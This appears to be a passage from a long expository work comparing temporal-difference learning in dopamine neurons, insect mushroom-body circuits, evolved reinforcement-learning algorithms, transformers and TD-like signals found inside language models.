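### Dividing one error among many neurons

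Variety among dopamine neurons can be consistent with TD learning. Neurons differ in optimism and discounting, which supports distributional learning, and they can also respond to different features of a task. In one experiment, mice ran along a virtual corridor with towers on both sides and got a reward if they turned towards the side with more towers. As they ran, some dopamine neurons responded to the mouse's position, some to the direction it faced and some to towers on one side. When the reward came, the neurons responded much more alike.

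Rachel Lee, Nathaniel Daw and co-workers proposed that each neuron carries part of an ordinary TD error. As in Montague's model, the brain predicts value as a weighted sum of features, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on. Each of N neurons computes an error for its own feature:

δᵢ(t) = r(t)/N + γwᵢxᵢ(t+1) − wᵢxᵢ(t)

These errors sum exactly to the usual TD error. In the example below, a tower appears on the left, there is no reward yet and γ is 1.

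| | Position | Left towers | Right towers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value before the tower | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Predicted value after it | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Error | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The middle neuron, if recorded alone, might appear to detect towers on the left. But reward enters every neuron's formula in the same way, which explains why the neurons respond so similarly at the end. Dopamine fibres branch so widely that the separate errors may mix in the striatum, which would then receive something close to the ordinary TD error.

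Lee's group predicted that a neuron would respond more strongly to a tower on its preferred side when that side was already ahead, because another tower there makes a correct choice more likely. A neuron that only detected towers should respond equally to every tower on that side. The group found the predicted pattern when they reanalysed the existing mouse recordings.

*Reward Bases* describes a different division, with a separate TD error for each kind of reward. Suppose a place is worth 0.8 for its food and 0.1 for its water. An animal that stores both values can use the food value when hungry and switch to the water value as soon as it gets thirsty. This would avoid a problem Schultz and colleagues had raised, in which a thirsty animal approaches food. The neural evidence is preliminary because it comes from a small set of recordings in one monkey.

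A dopamine neuron's prediction error may also reflect only part of what the animal knows. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* found that dopamine in the upper, outer striatum fitted the difference between the actual reward and the reward predicted from the current stimulus alone.

These models still tie every error to reward, so they do not explain why dopamine responded to Costa's neutral cues. But errors about neutral events do not rule out a role for dopamine in learning value. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reports that activity in the dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area creates representations of value.

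### The successor representation

In 1993, Peter Dayan, one of the theorists who recognized the TD error in Schultz's data, published a way for a TD learner to predict situations instead of reward. His "successor representation" stores, for each situation s, how often the learner expects to be in every other situation x from then on, with later visits counted for less. This number is M(s, x). The learner separately stores the reward it expects in each situation, R(x), and combines the two to get value:

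V(s) = M(s, x₁)R(x₁) + M(s, x₂)R(x₂) + …

The error for a particular situation x has the same form as the TD error, with a visit to x in place of reward, so the learner still bootstraps:

δₓ = (1 if the learner is now in x, otherwise 0) + γM(next situation, x) − M(present situation, x)

The successor representation can explain sensory preconditioning. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a light always follows a tone. M(tone, light) becomes 0.9, but the tone's value stays at zero because there is no reward. If the light is later paired with food worth 1, R(light) becomes 1. The tone's value is then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, even though the rat has not heard the tone since food was introduced.

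In 2018, Matthew Gardner, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and Samuel Gershman proposed that dopamine carries errors of this general type. Their proposal explains why stimulating dopamine neurons could link two neutral cues. But if the tone has a value of 0.9, rats should treat it as a reward, and Sharpe's rats did not.

The explanation also depends on food coming during the light. If the learner treats food as a separate situation after the light, M(tone, food) is still zero, because the rat has not heard the tone since it started getting food. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* suggests that the brain could learn this missing link by replaying past events.

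The successor representation also requires a separate error for each situation. A single broadcast signal cannot supply these, so different dopamine neurons would have to carry different errors. Thomas Stalnaker and colleagues reported in 2019 that the pattern of activity across a group of dopamine neurons indicated which unexpected reward a rat had received. It is less clear how dopamine fibres, which branch widely, could deliver each error to the right connections.

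### How much has to match?

These findings could mean that evolution and engineers share a family of learning rules. Engineers had already developed something similar for most of the new signals, and modern programs often combine several learning rules, as the brain seems to. On this reading, TD learning was the first of these rules that anyone recognized in dopamine.

On the other reading, "prediction error" has become too loose a term to count as a match. Almost any learner that tries to predict accurately will have one. Suppose it predicts p, the outcome is y, and it measures its mistake as ½(y − p)². The quickest way to reduce it is to change p in proportion to y − p, which is a prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa note that scientists also use prediction errors to explain perception and the control of movement.

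The definition of a prediction error has also become less strict. The monkey recordings were persuasive partly because dopamine activity dipped when expected juice didn't arrive. Greenstreet's group never saw a dip in the tail of the striatum when a mouse moved, so they removed negative errors from their model. Costa and colleagues write that their hypothesis does not require errors to "be exactly similar, carry valence, or be bidirectional". If any response that shrinks as an event becomes predictable is an error, few recordings could contradict the idea that dopamine carries prediction errors.

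Bootstrapping is a stricter test, because a learner can correct its errors without it.

| Proposed dopamine signal | Does a later prediction correct an earlier one? | Earlier method in engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted reward | Yes | TD learning |
| Error in predicted action | No | Widrow-Hoff rule |
| Error in predicting neutral events | Yes in the successor representation, but untested in the recordings | Successor representation |
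| Learning rate for a policy | Not required | Policy-gradient methods, though these do not require a reward signal that sets the rate |

By this test, there is good evidence only for the reward signal. Costa's rats learned pairs of cues, which a learner could do by comparing each cue with the one it expected. A longer chain of neutral cues would be more informative, because bootstrapping should move the error back from the last cue towards the first.

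It also matters whether a theory came before the data it explains. Researchers applied Dayan's decades-old method to dopamine only after experiments had linked dopamine with learning about neutral stimuli. Lee's group already knew that dopamine neurons varied, but its prediction about the towers was new. The action prediction error has stronger support on this count, because Miller's and Bogacz's models described it before Greenstreet's group tested for it. But those models came from research on habits and the brain, so their success is weak evidence about whether engineers would have found the rule on their own.

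## Prediction errors in insects

Monkeys, rats and mice inherited their dopamine neurons from a common ancestor, so the error signals in all three count as one case of evolution reaching the rule. Insects might be a second case. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and they learn from reward with far smaller brains. If insects use the same rule and evolved it independently, that would be better evidence that the rule is easy to reach.

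### A neuron that stands in for sugar

A honeybee sticks out its proboscis, or tongue, when it tastes sugar water. After a single pairing of an odour with food, it will do so in response to the odour alone. Hammer (1993), in *An identified neuron mediates the unconditioned stimulus in associative olfactory learning*, identified a neuron, VUMmx1, that could take the place of the food. When Hammer paired an odour with an electric current that made the neuron fire, and gave no sugar, the bees still learned the odour. VUMmx1 is one of ten similar cells that respond to sugar, according to *In Search for the Retrievable Memory Trace in an Insect Brain*. It releases octopamine, a chemical related to noradrenaline. Its burst of activity outlasts the taste of sugar, and its branches reach all the main odour-processing areas of the brain, as *Olfactory coding in honeybees* describes.

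This experiment resembled the later optogenetic experiments in rats and had the same limitation. An untrained bee expects no sugar, so the reward and the prediction error are the same size. Replacing sugar with stimulation therefore cannot show which of the two the neuron normally signals.

Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, who later explained the monkey recordings, assumed that a neuron like this one signals the prediction error. In *Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning*, they used this idea to model an experiment on bumblebees by Leslie Real and co-workers. Every blue artificial flower held 2 microlitres of nectar. A third of the yellow flowers held 6 microlitres and the rest were empty, so both colours gave the same amount on average. The bees made 85% of their visits to blue flowers. When the experimenters swapped the colours, the bees switched within one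 to three visits.

The model bee stores one prediction for each colour and usually picks the colour with the higher prediction. After each flower, it corrects that colour's prediction by a fraction of the error. The model fitted best when this fraction was 0.9, so a single empty yellow flower cut the prediction for yellow to a tenth of its previous value. The nectar signal also levels off as volume grows. If 2 microlitres count as 1 and 6 microlitres count as 2 instead of 3, yellow flowers are worth only two thirds as much as blue ones on average. The model bee made 83% of its visits to blue flowers, so it avoided risk without learning a distribution of rewards.

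Montague and colleagues presented their general rule as TD learning. In that rule, the error also includes the change in prediction when a flying bee looks from a yellow flower to a blue one. For the simulations, they simplified the rule so that the bee learned only when it sampled a flower. This removes bootstrapping and leaves a rule very close to Rescorla-Wagner. The good fit is evidence that bees learn from prediction errors, but not that they use TD learning. A fuller version of the model from 1995 placed the bee in a simulated three-dimensional world.

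### How a fly learns an odour

Most of the later work uses the fruit fly *Drosophila*, in which researchers can record from particular types of neuron or switch them on and off. Flies learn about odours in the mushroom body, a structure on each side of the brain with about 2,000 odour-responsive neurons called Kenyon cells. Each odour activates roughly 5 to 10% of them. The Kenyon cells connect to output neurons, some of which make the fly approach an odour while others make it avoid it. Dopamine neurons divide the mushroom body into compartments, each with its own output neurons. Yamada, Bushey and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical architecture of dopaminergic circuits enables second-order conditioning in Drosophila*, count 16 compartments and 20 types of dopamine neuron.

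Dopamine forms memories in the fly by weakening connections between neurons. When sugar accompanies an odour, it activates dopamine neurons in a cluster called PAM, which weaken the connections between the Kenyon cells active at the time and the output neurons for avoidance. The next time the fly smells the odour, it approaches. An electric shock activates a different cluster, PPL1, which weakens the connections to the output neurons for approach.

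In *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons in regulating innate and learned behaviors*, Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that activating all of the flies' reward neurons caused immediate aversion in tests of feeding, movement and choice of place. Yet the flies later approached cues that had been paired with the activation. This separates the neurons' role in teaching from immediate attraction more cleanly than most experiments in mammals do.

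### Reward or error?

Most models of the mushroom body treat dopamine as a signal of the reward or punishment itself. In *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors in a model of the Drosophila mushroom body*, Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021) say this is because researchers had no direct evidence of error signals in the mushroom body and because blocking seemed weak in insects.

If flies learned without prediction errors, each drop of sugar would weaken the connections to avoidance a little more until they reached zero. After enough training, a fly would like an odour that predicts a small reward as much as one that predicts a large reward. Forgetting, or dopamine responses that fade with repetition, could also prevent this, so stable preferences do not prove that flies use prediction errors.

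Better evidence comes from matching, in which an animal divides its choices between options according to how much reward each has given. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* concluded that flies match by changing connections in the mushroom body, and that this learning involves an expectation of reward. It did not establish how the fly calculates the expectation or compares it with the reward.

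Many output neurons send signals back to dopamine neurons, which suggests a possible answer. In the model from Bennett and colleagues, reward dopamine neurons add the reward to the activity of output neurons that promote avoidance, and punishment dopamine neurons add the punishment to the activity of those that promote approach. The prediction error is the difference in activity between the two types of dopamine neuron. The table shows this for a sugar reward of 1, leaving out the steady input that both types receive from Kenyon cells.

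| | Approach output | Avoidance output | Reward neurons | Punishment neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pairing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Partly learned | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Fully learned | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The circuit as a whole computes a prediction error, but its reward neurons still respond strongly to sugar that the fly fully expects. A researcher who recorded only those neurons might conclude that they signal reward.

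The known anatomy does not quite fit the model. Each connection would need dopamine from both types of neuron to use the difference, but experiments suggest that it gets dopamine from only one. Bennett's group tried two solutions. One keeps to the known wiring but limits how large a prediction the fly can learn. The other adds connections that have been seen in larvae but whose function is unknown. The group compared both versions with 439 behavioural experiments from 14 earlier studies. The effects of switching neurons on or off in the model correlated with those in real flies at 0.68 and 0.65, so the comparison did not favour either version.

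Both versions also treat a trial as a single moment, as the Rescorla-Wagner rule does. *Reinforcement Learning as a Robotics-Inspired Framework for Insect Navigation* (2024) describes a TD version in which dopamine neurons carry the TD error and output neurons carry the value. Bennett's group wrote that it was not yet clear how the mushroom body could perform TD learning.

### When the shock stops

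If flies learn from prediction errors, the absence of an expected shock should work like a reward. McCurdy, Sareen and colleagues tested this in *Dopaminergic mechanism underlying reward-encoding of punishment omission during reversal learning in Drosophila* (2021). They paired one odour with shock five times, then presented that odour without shock and paired a second odour with shock instead. Of the 17 types of dopamine neuron they recorded, only PAM-β′2a, which belongs to the reward cluster, changed its response after the switch. Its response to the first odour had fallen while the flies were learning to fear that odour, and rose again after a single trial without shock. Silencing these neurons during the trials without shock left flies more afraid of the odour, and activating them left flies less afraid.

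The signal has the right sign for a prediction error, but the circuit may not subtract the expected outcome from the actual one. Once the shock stops, it no longer activates the punishment neurons, so the connections they had weakened can recover. The odour then activates an output neuron for approach more strongly, and that neuron excites PAM-β′2a. McCurdy's group measured the response to the odour, whereas the monkeys' neurons fired less when juice was due.

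Extinction, in which the shock stops and is not paired with another odour, also depends on dopamine. Bennett's group cites experiments by Johannes Felsenberg and co-workers, who found that flies kept their fear of an odour if their reward neurons were blocked while they smelled it without shock. Blocking punishment neurons likewise preserved a liking for an odour after the sugar stopped. The two clusters therefore update each other's memories, as expected if each signals errors in one direction.

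However, some dopamine activity works against this correction. *Avoidance engages dopaminergic punishment in Drosophila* paired odours with backward movement, which the experimenters triggered with light. Moving backwards activated punishment neurons and supported a memory of the odour as something to avoid. Retreating from a feared odour can thus help to maintain the fear even if no shock comes, so the fear lasts longer than it would in a learner that used only prediction errors.

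### Learning from a learned odour

Flies show second-order conditioning, as Pavlov's dog did with the black square. Yamada's group first gave flies an odour with sugar for five minutes. The next day, they presented a new odour for 20 seconds, followed immediately by 10 seconds of the old one, without sugar. After five rounds, the flies preferred the new odour to another that had been presented alone. The preference did not form when flies smelled the two odours together before the sugar training, so they showed no sensory preconditioning in this task.

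The researchers also traced the circuit, in which one compartment, α1, holds a lasting memory of the first odour. When the fly smells that odour again, an intermediate neuron, SMP108, responds more strongly than before and causes dopamine release in other compartments, where a memory of the new odour then forms. König, Khalili and colleagues (2019) studied the corresponding arrangement for punishment in *An optogenetic analogue of second-order reinforcement in Drosophila*.

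In the TD formula, this circuit supplies γV(t+1), the term that the Rescorla-Wagner rule lacks. But the experiment does not show that the fly subtracts V(t), its earlier prediction. Jürgensen, Schmitt and Nawrot found several simple circuits that could produce second-order conditioning (*Minimal circuit motifs for second-order conditioning in the insect mushroom body*, 2024). In some of these circuits, Kenyon cells activate dopamine neurons directly, without feedback from output neurons.

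### Blocking in flies, locusts and crickets

Blocking experiments test whether animals learn from the difference between the reward they receive and the reward they predicted. Yamada's group reported a blocking effect in flies, using light to activate their sugar-sensing neurons as the reward. The flies learned less about an odour paired with this activation if another odour that already predicted it came first. But many other insect experiments found only partial blocking.

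Bennett's group argues that partial blocking is compatible with learning from errors, because a mixture of odours does not activate the same Kenyon cells as its parts do separately. Suppose ten cells together predict a reward of 1 after odour X, and four of them stop responding when the experimenter adds odour Y. The prediction drops to 0.6, which leaves an error of 0.4, so the fly learns about Y. If this is right, blocking should be stronger when the two cues involve different senses, because such cues are less likely to interfere with each other. Strong blocking did occur in locust experiments that used cues from different senses.

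The most thorough behavioural work is on crickets. Mizunami, Terao and Alvarez (2018) report in *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* that blocking occurred even with a single combined trial. This counts against theories in which an animal learns to ignore a useless new cue, since the animal would need at least one trial to learn this.

*Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning* describes "auto-blocking", in which a cue blocks learning about itself. Crickets first received an odour with water while a drug blocked octopamine, and they showed no sign of learning. They also failed to learn when trained with the same odour after the drug had worn off. They had apparently learned to expect the water during the first training without learning to respond to the odour, so the water no longer surprised them. Terao and Mizunami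 (2017), in *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning in insects*, found blocking and auto-blocking with salt water as a punishment, and linked them to dopamine. These experiments relied on drugs and behavioural tests, so they support the existence of an error signal but do not show what any neuron does from moment to moment.

### Recordings from fly dopamine neurons

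For years, the main recordings were evidence against an error signal in flies. In *Trace Conditioning in Drosophila Induces Associative Plasticity in Mushroom Body Kenyon Cells* (2017), Dylla, Raiser and colleagues trained flies with an odour followed by a shock. In most compartments, the dopamine response to the odour became stronger than in untrained flies, which fits TD learning. The response to the shock also shrank, but by about as much in flies that received the odour and the shock 90 seconds apart. Dylla's group concluded that the neurons were simply responding less to a repeated shock. Bennett's group thought the data were inconclusive.

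Later recordings showed that learned value does affect these neurons. *Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics* tracked electrical activity in more than 500 flies and found that PPL1 neurons signalled both the inborn and the learned value of odours. A neuron could signal both without computing a prediction error, which would require subtracting what the fly expected.

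In *Multi-timescale learning signals in Drosophila dopaminergic neurons*, Choi, Srinivasan and Grover (2026) report the clearest error signal so far. They recorded PPM3 dopamine neurons while flies learned that a cue predicted punishment. With training, the response moved from the punishment to the cue. Activity fell when an expected punishment did not come and rose when the punishment was stronger than expected. The same neurons showed both the cue response and the dip, the combination that made the monkey recordings persuasive.

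These results still differ from those in monkeys. The errors concern punishment, and PPM3 neurons belong to neither of the clusters that supply the mushroom body. When Choi and colleagues put a gap between the cue and the punishment, the neurons also became active in anticipation of the punishment. This activity looks more like a prediction than a TD error. It may have the same explanation as dopamine ramps in rodents, but that explanation is disputed.

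### One origin or several?

Flies and mammals may have inherited error-driven learning from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. *Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila* leans towards separate evolution. It notes that dopamine circuits in fly larvae resemble those in adult flies and mammals, and suggests that there may be few efficient solutions. But inheritance would also produce this resemblance, and larval and adult flies are not independent cases because they share a genome.

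In honeybees, octopamine signals sugar reward and dopamine signals shock, according to *Aversive gustatory learning and perception in honey bees*. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* proposes the same division for crickets. In flies, dopamine signals both, and blocking octopamine neurons had no significant effect on memories of sugar in *Shared mushroom body circuits underlie visual and olfactory memories in Drosophila*. Flies are more closely related to bees than to crickets, so the simplest history is that early insects used octopamine for reward and the flies' ancestors later switched to dopamine. Flies and monkeys would then have evolved the use of dopamine for reward independently.

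That history may be too simple, because octopamine could act partly through dopamine. Sika (2026), in *Reward or punishment?*, reports experiments at Leipzig University in which octopamine neurons played a central role in flies' learning by influencing the dopamine system. If octopamine works similarly in bees and crickets, their chemistry differs less from that of flies than it seems.

Differences in how connections change also suggest separate evolution. A burst of dopamine strengthens active connections onto D1 neurons in the mammalian striatum but weakens active connections in the fly's mushroom body. The strengthening also requires the receiving neuron to be active, but the weakening apparently does not. However, Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth argued in 2013, based on similarities in wiring and developmental genes, that a different part of the insect brain, the central complex,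 shares an origin with the group of brain structures that includes the striatum. PPM3 neurons supply the central complex, so the best error signal in flies comes from the region with the strongest case for a common origin.

Comparing more kinds of animal could help to show whether insects and vertebrates inherited error signals from a common ancestor or evolved them separately. If the common ancestor had these signals, they should appear in many other groups, such as marine worms and molluscs, and similar genes should mark the neurons that deliver the prediction. If insects evolved them separately, their closer relatives should often lack them, and the neurons that deliver the prediction should develop from unrelated types of cell. Researchers have looked for error signals in too few species to make this comparison. Second-order conditioning occurs in many vertebrates and invertebrates, but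 that is consistent with either history.

A mixed history seems most likely. The common ancestor probably already used dopamine or a related chemical to change connections after important events, and later lineages may have added the feedback that turns this signal into an error signal. That would have been a small step, because most of the parts were already in place. Insects provide fairly good evidence of learning from errors but only early evidence of TD learning, and it isn't yet safe to conclude that either evolved independently in insects.

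## Computer searches that found the rule again

Researchers can rerun a computer search, unlike the evolution of insects, and change the conditions to see whether it still finds TD learning. They also know which parts the search could use and how many rules it tried. The search uses no data on animals, although the people who design it usually know TD learning well.

Yael Niv and co-workers ran an early search of this kind in 2002, using simulated bees like the one in Montague's model. They chose the general form of the learning rule and used a genetic algorithm, a program that copies the most successful candidates with small random changes, to set its numbers. The evolved bees adapted quickly when the flowers' rewards changed. They also avoided risk, even without the levelling-off nectar signal in Montague's model. But the bees got their nectar as soon as they landed, so they could do well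 without bootstrapping. Later searches used tasks in which the reward could come long after the action that earned it.

### Evolving a formula

Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for the formula that a learner uses to measure its mistakes. The learner was a neural network that scored each possible action and usually took the highest-scoring one. After each step, it adjusted its weights to reduce the formula's output, called the loss.

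The search could build a formula from up to 20 operations of 26 kinds, such as adding, subtracting and taking a maximum. It began with 300 random formulas. In each round it added a new formula and discarded the oldest. It usually made the new formula by picking 25 existing ones at random and changing one operation in the best of them, but about one time in twenty it generated a random formula instead. Every new formula first had to pass a test on CartPole, a computer version of the pole-balancing problem that Barto, Sutton and Anderson had used. About 70% of the new formulas did the same thing as earlier ones, so the program skipped them. The search ran for about three days on 300 processors and evaluated around 20,000 formulas.

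When the formulas had to work both on CartPole and on a task of landing a spacecraft, the search arrived at

loss = (Q(s, a) − (r + γ × highest Q in the next situation))²

Q(s, a) is the score of action a in situation s. The expression inside the outer brackets is the TD error from Watkins's Q-learning with its sign reversed, which makes no difference after squaring. When CartPole was the only task, the search found the same formula without γ.

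This formula takes only seven operations, but with 26 kinds to choose from, there are about 8 billion possible sequences of that length, so 20,000 random guesses would probably have missed it. Restrictions on which types of data could go together ruled out many of these, but selection probably helped too. If so, partly correct formulas already worked better than useless ones, and the search could improve step by step.

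However, Co-Reyes and colleagues had supplied most of the parts, including the discount factor, the idea of scoring actions and the use of the next situation. They also provided a second, slowly updated copy of the scoring network, a device that engineers had developed for Q-learning. The search still had to find that an action's score should move towards the reward plus the discounted best score in the next situation.

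The group also ran searches that started from the TD formula instead of random ones. One search produced a rule that adds a tenth of the action's score to the squared error, which keeps scores low. This rule matched or beat the original on almost every task, and on the Atari game Road Runner it scored 65,516, compared with 39,544 for the original. But its predictions were well below the true values. A search that selects for reward can therefore move away from accurate prediction once it has found TD learning.

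### An update rule with no formula

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) supplied no definition of value. The learner had a policy, and for each situation it also produced 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. A second neural network served as the update rule. It processed 20 steps of experience at a time and set targets for both the policy and the numbers. The numbers could affect the learner's behaviour only if the update rule came to use them.

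The search adjusted the update rule's weights to increase the reward learners earned in 15 simple environments. Some were small grids with objects to collect, and others were chains in which the first choice determined a reward at the end. The search ran 960 learners in parallel for about 10 billion steps in total, which took about a day on 16 cores of Google's AI chips.

The 30 numbers came to represent something like value. Some became large around rewards, and then became large in neighbouring squares too. From these numbers, a small network could estimate the true values almost as accurately as from values learned by TD. It could also estimate values for steeper discounting, which is not possible from a single value. Dopamine neurons with different discount rates may carry similar information.

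Many episodes lasted far longer than 20 steps, so the update rule often had to update the learner before the final reward arrived, and it came to bootstrap from the learner's own predictions. When Oh and colleagues gave the rule ordinary values from TD learning instead of letting it develop its own predictions, it did much worse on the training tasks.

The design made bootstrapping possible by giving the update rule, at every step, the 30 numbers for the present situation and for the next one, along with the discount factor. The 20-step limit made bootstrapping useful. The search adjusted the update rule using a standard actor-critic method with its own values, which the rule never had access to. Training was very unstable without several added constraints. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2020) reported that a program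 could also discover bootstrapping from its own experience while it was learning.

The rule from the simple environments beat human scores on 14 of 57 Atari games, though established methods still did better overall. Junhyuk Oh and another team at DeepMind later ran a much larger search, published in *Nature* in December 2025 as *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. The search produced a rule called Disco57, which outperformed the existing hand-made rules on Atari and also worked on unfamiliar benchmarks, including the dungeon game NetHack. A version from a more varied set of environments did even better.

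According to Google DeepMind's project page, *disco rl*, the discovered predictions identify upcoming events that ordinary value does not distinguish, such as large rewards and changes in how varied the agent's choices will be. The rule may still use bootstrapping, but in the larger search, predicting more than value evidently helped. TD learning may therefore be easy to reach without being the best rule available.

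Some newer searches use a language model to propose the changes. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), such a search improved on soft actor-critic, a standard method, by a median of 39.8% over 17 tasks. Even if such a search found TD learning, that would not be independent evidence that the rule is easy to find, because the language model was almost certainly trained on many descriptions of it.

### TD learning in the layers of a transformer

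The searches above looked for learning rules that change a network's weights. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can also learn without changing its weights. Its answers on a new task improve as its input, or context, includes more examples of the task. The network's layers must therefore carry out some procedure for learning from the examples while processing the input.

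Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this procedure can be TD learning. They gave a transformer a list of n steps from a task, each with the features of the present situation, the discounted features of the next one and the reward. With suitable weights, every layer performs the calculation

new w = old w + (1/n) × sum over all steps of [δ × features of the present situation]

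Here w is the set of weights that turns features into a predicted value, and δ is the TD error. w exists only while the transformer processes the input, and the transformer's own weights don't change.

The earlier example of a light, a delay and a reward of 1 has two steps, so each layer corrects a value by half its error. After one layer, the delay is worth 0.5 and the light 0. After two layers they are worth 0.75 and 0.25, and after three, 0.875 and 0.5. The animal in that example reached the same values over its first three trials. The transformer needs only one trial because each layer processes that trial again.

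Wang's group then trained a three-layer transformer on 4,000 randomly generated prediction tasks, with all its weights free to change. The weights, averaged over 30 runs, closely matched those in the proof. The group also proved that other weights would implement a known alternative to TD, but training did not produce them. TD learning did not appear when every task used the same features or the same probabilities of moving between situations. Presumably the transformer could then store part of the answer in its weights, which made a general method less necessary.

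The group had trained this transformer with TD learning, so the training method might explain the result. In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) checked this by training some transformers on the full sum of later rewards, with no bootstrapping. These transformers ended up with essentially the same weights as others trained with TD learning.

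But the training input gave the transformers unusual help. It listed every situation once, together with the average of what came next. With this information, the calculation in each layer reduces to

new V(s) = r(s) + γ × average V of the next situation

This is Bellman's dynamic programming, not TD learning. The same weights perform TD learning when the input contains sampled experience instead of averages, as it did in the tests after training. The experiment is good evidence that training without bootstrapping can produce a procedure that bootstraps, but the transformers did not have to learn from samples to find it.

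These proofs also used a simplified form of attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, extended the proofs to standard attention. In their version, a fixed operation between layers shifts each prediction back by one step, so the transformer can make the same comparison even though its input does not list the next situation beside the present one. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) extends this work from predicting values to Q-learning.

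### A TD-like signal in a language model

Language models first learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in ordinary text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for TD errors in Meta's language model Llama 3 70B while it solved small tasks from context.

In the first task, Llama made an unrewarded choice between left and right, which led to one of two situations where it chose again for a reward. It had to learn which first choice led to the better situation. It often found the best policy within 30 attempts, while a smaller version of Llama did no better than chance. A Q-learning model predicted Llama's choices better than a model that learned only from immediate reward, and much better than one that repeated earlier choices.

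Llama represents each token as 8,192 numbers at every layer, and a single number can contribute to many unrelated concepts. Demircan and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite this activity as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time. They ran a simulated Q-learner on the same sequence of choices and rewards, calculated its TD errors, and looked for features that rose and fell with those errors. They then switched off the features that matched best to see what changed.

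| Task for Llama | Correlation of the chosen features with TD error | Effect of switching them off |
|---|---|---|
| Make two choices in a row for a reward | 0.58 | Less reward, and choices less like Q-learning |
| Predict the moves of a Q-learner in a 5 × 5 grid | At least 0.75 for each of four features | Less accurate predictions |
| Predict the next item in a sequence without rewards | 0.60 | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

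In the sequence task, the items formed three groups with few links between the groups. The errors came from Dayan's successor representation, which predicts future situations instead of reward. They matched Llama's features much better than did a simpler measure of how surprising each item was, whose best correlation was 0.18.

The interventions provide stronger evidence than correlations alone. In the first two tasks, switching off features unrelated to TD error had little effect. In the first task, forcing the TD-like feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the signals for value and TD error in later layers, so the feature seems to contribute to the calculation.

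But a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the researchers had picked the best match from many features across 80 layers. They also trained separate autoencoders for each task, so it isn't clear that Llama uses one general TD signal. They did not work out how Llama computes the error. Nobody told Llama to use TD learning, but it may have picked up the method from its training text, which very probably included explanations of it and descriptions of people and animals learning from reward.

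### What a probe can show

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reported "dopamine neurons" in language models solving mathematics problems. The researchers found these neurons with a probe, a small network that learns to predict a quantity from a larger network's activity.

To get the TD errors, they divided each solution into paragraphs. At the end of each paragraph, they had the model finish the solution several times and measured the share of correct answers. If this share rose from 0.3 to 0.8 over one paragraph, the TD error, without discounting, was +0.5. They trained the probe to predict these errors from the model's activity, using only paragraphs where the share changed by more than 0.3. Then they removed the probe's least important inputs and found that it still worked with a very small fraction of its inputs. The remaining inputs are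 the dopamine neurons. In one example, the activity of such a neuron peaked at key steps in a correct solution, and in another example it dipped when the model made a mistake.

A probe can succeed even if the network never calculates a TD error. Suppose the network stores the reward, 0, in one neuron, the value of the previous situation, 0.4, in another, and the value of the present situation, 0.7, in a third. The probe can learn to calculate the TD error, 0.3, by adding the reward to the present value and subtracting the previous one.

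Even if the network calculates the error, it may not learn from it. The monkey recordings left the same doubt about dopamine until researchers could switch dopamine neurons on and off. In Xu's experiments, the language model's weights do not change while it works on a problem, so the model may not learn anything from a signal that tracks progress through a solution.

Xu and colleagues did intervene on a second group, "value neurons", whose activity predicts whether the final answer will be right. The table shows the effect of silencing 1% of the neurons in one early layer of a model.

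| | Mathematics problems answered correctly | Factual questions answered correctly, two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 75.2% | 42.6% and 27.2% |
| Value neurons silenced | 37.0% | 46.2% and 24.2% |
| Random neurons silenced | 77.0% | Not reported |

Silencing these neurons harmed reasoning much more than factual recall, so they do more than carry readable information. It also made the dopamine neurons in later layers worse at predicting TD errors. But in another layer, silencing value neurons reduced the mathematics score to 1.2%, which looks more like a general failure of reasoning than the loss of a reward signal. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the chosen neurons may simply have unusually large activity.

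The main evidence that the dopamine neurons are useful comes from a different experiment, in which the model wrote four versions of each paragraph and the researchers kept the one that the dopamine probe rated highest. Across three models, this gave an average of 72.3% correct answers, compared with 66.1% when they picked a version at random. The signal is therefore accurate enough to guide a search run outside the model. To test whether the model itself learns from the signal, researchers would have to change the signal after one attempt and see whether the model behaves differently on the next.

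### How much the designers decided

Most of these searches left little alternative to bootstrapping. The formula that Co-Reyes and colleagues evolved could use only one step of experience at a time, so it could not wait for the final outcome. Oh's update rule could wait at most 20 steps. In the first transformer experiments, the input contained whole sequences, but the network could recover the order of the steps only by matching the next situation in one step with the present situation in another. That arrangement favours passing value back one step at a time.

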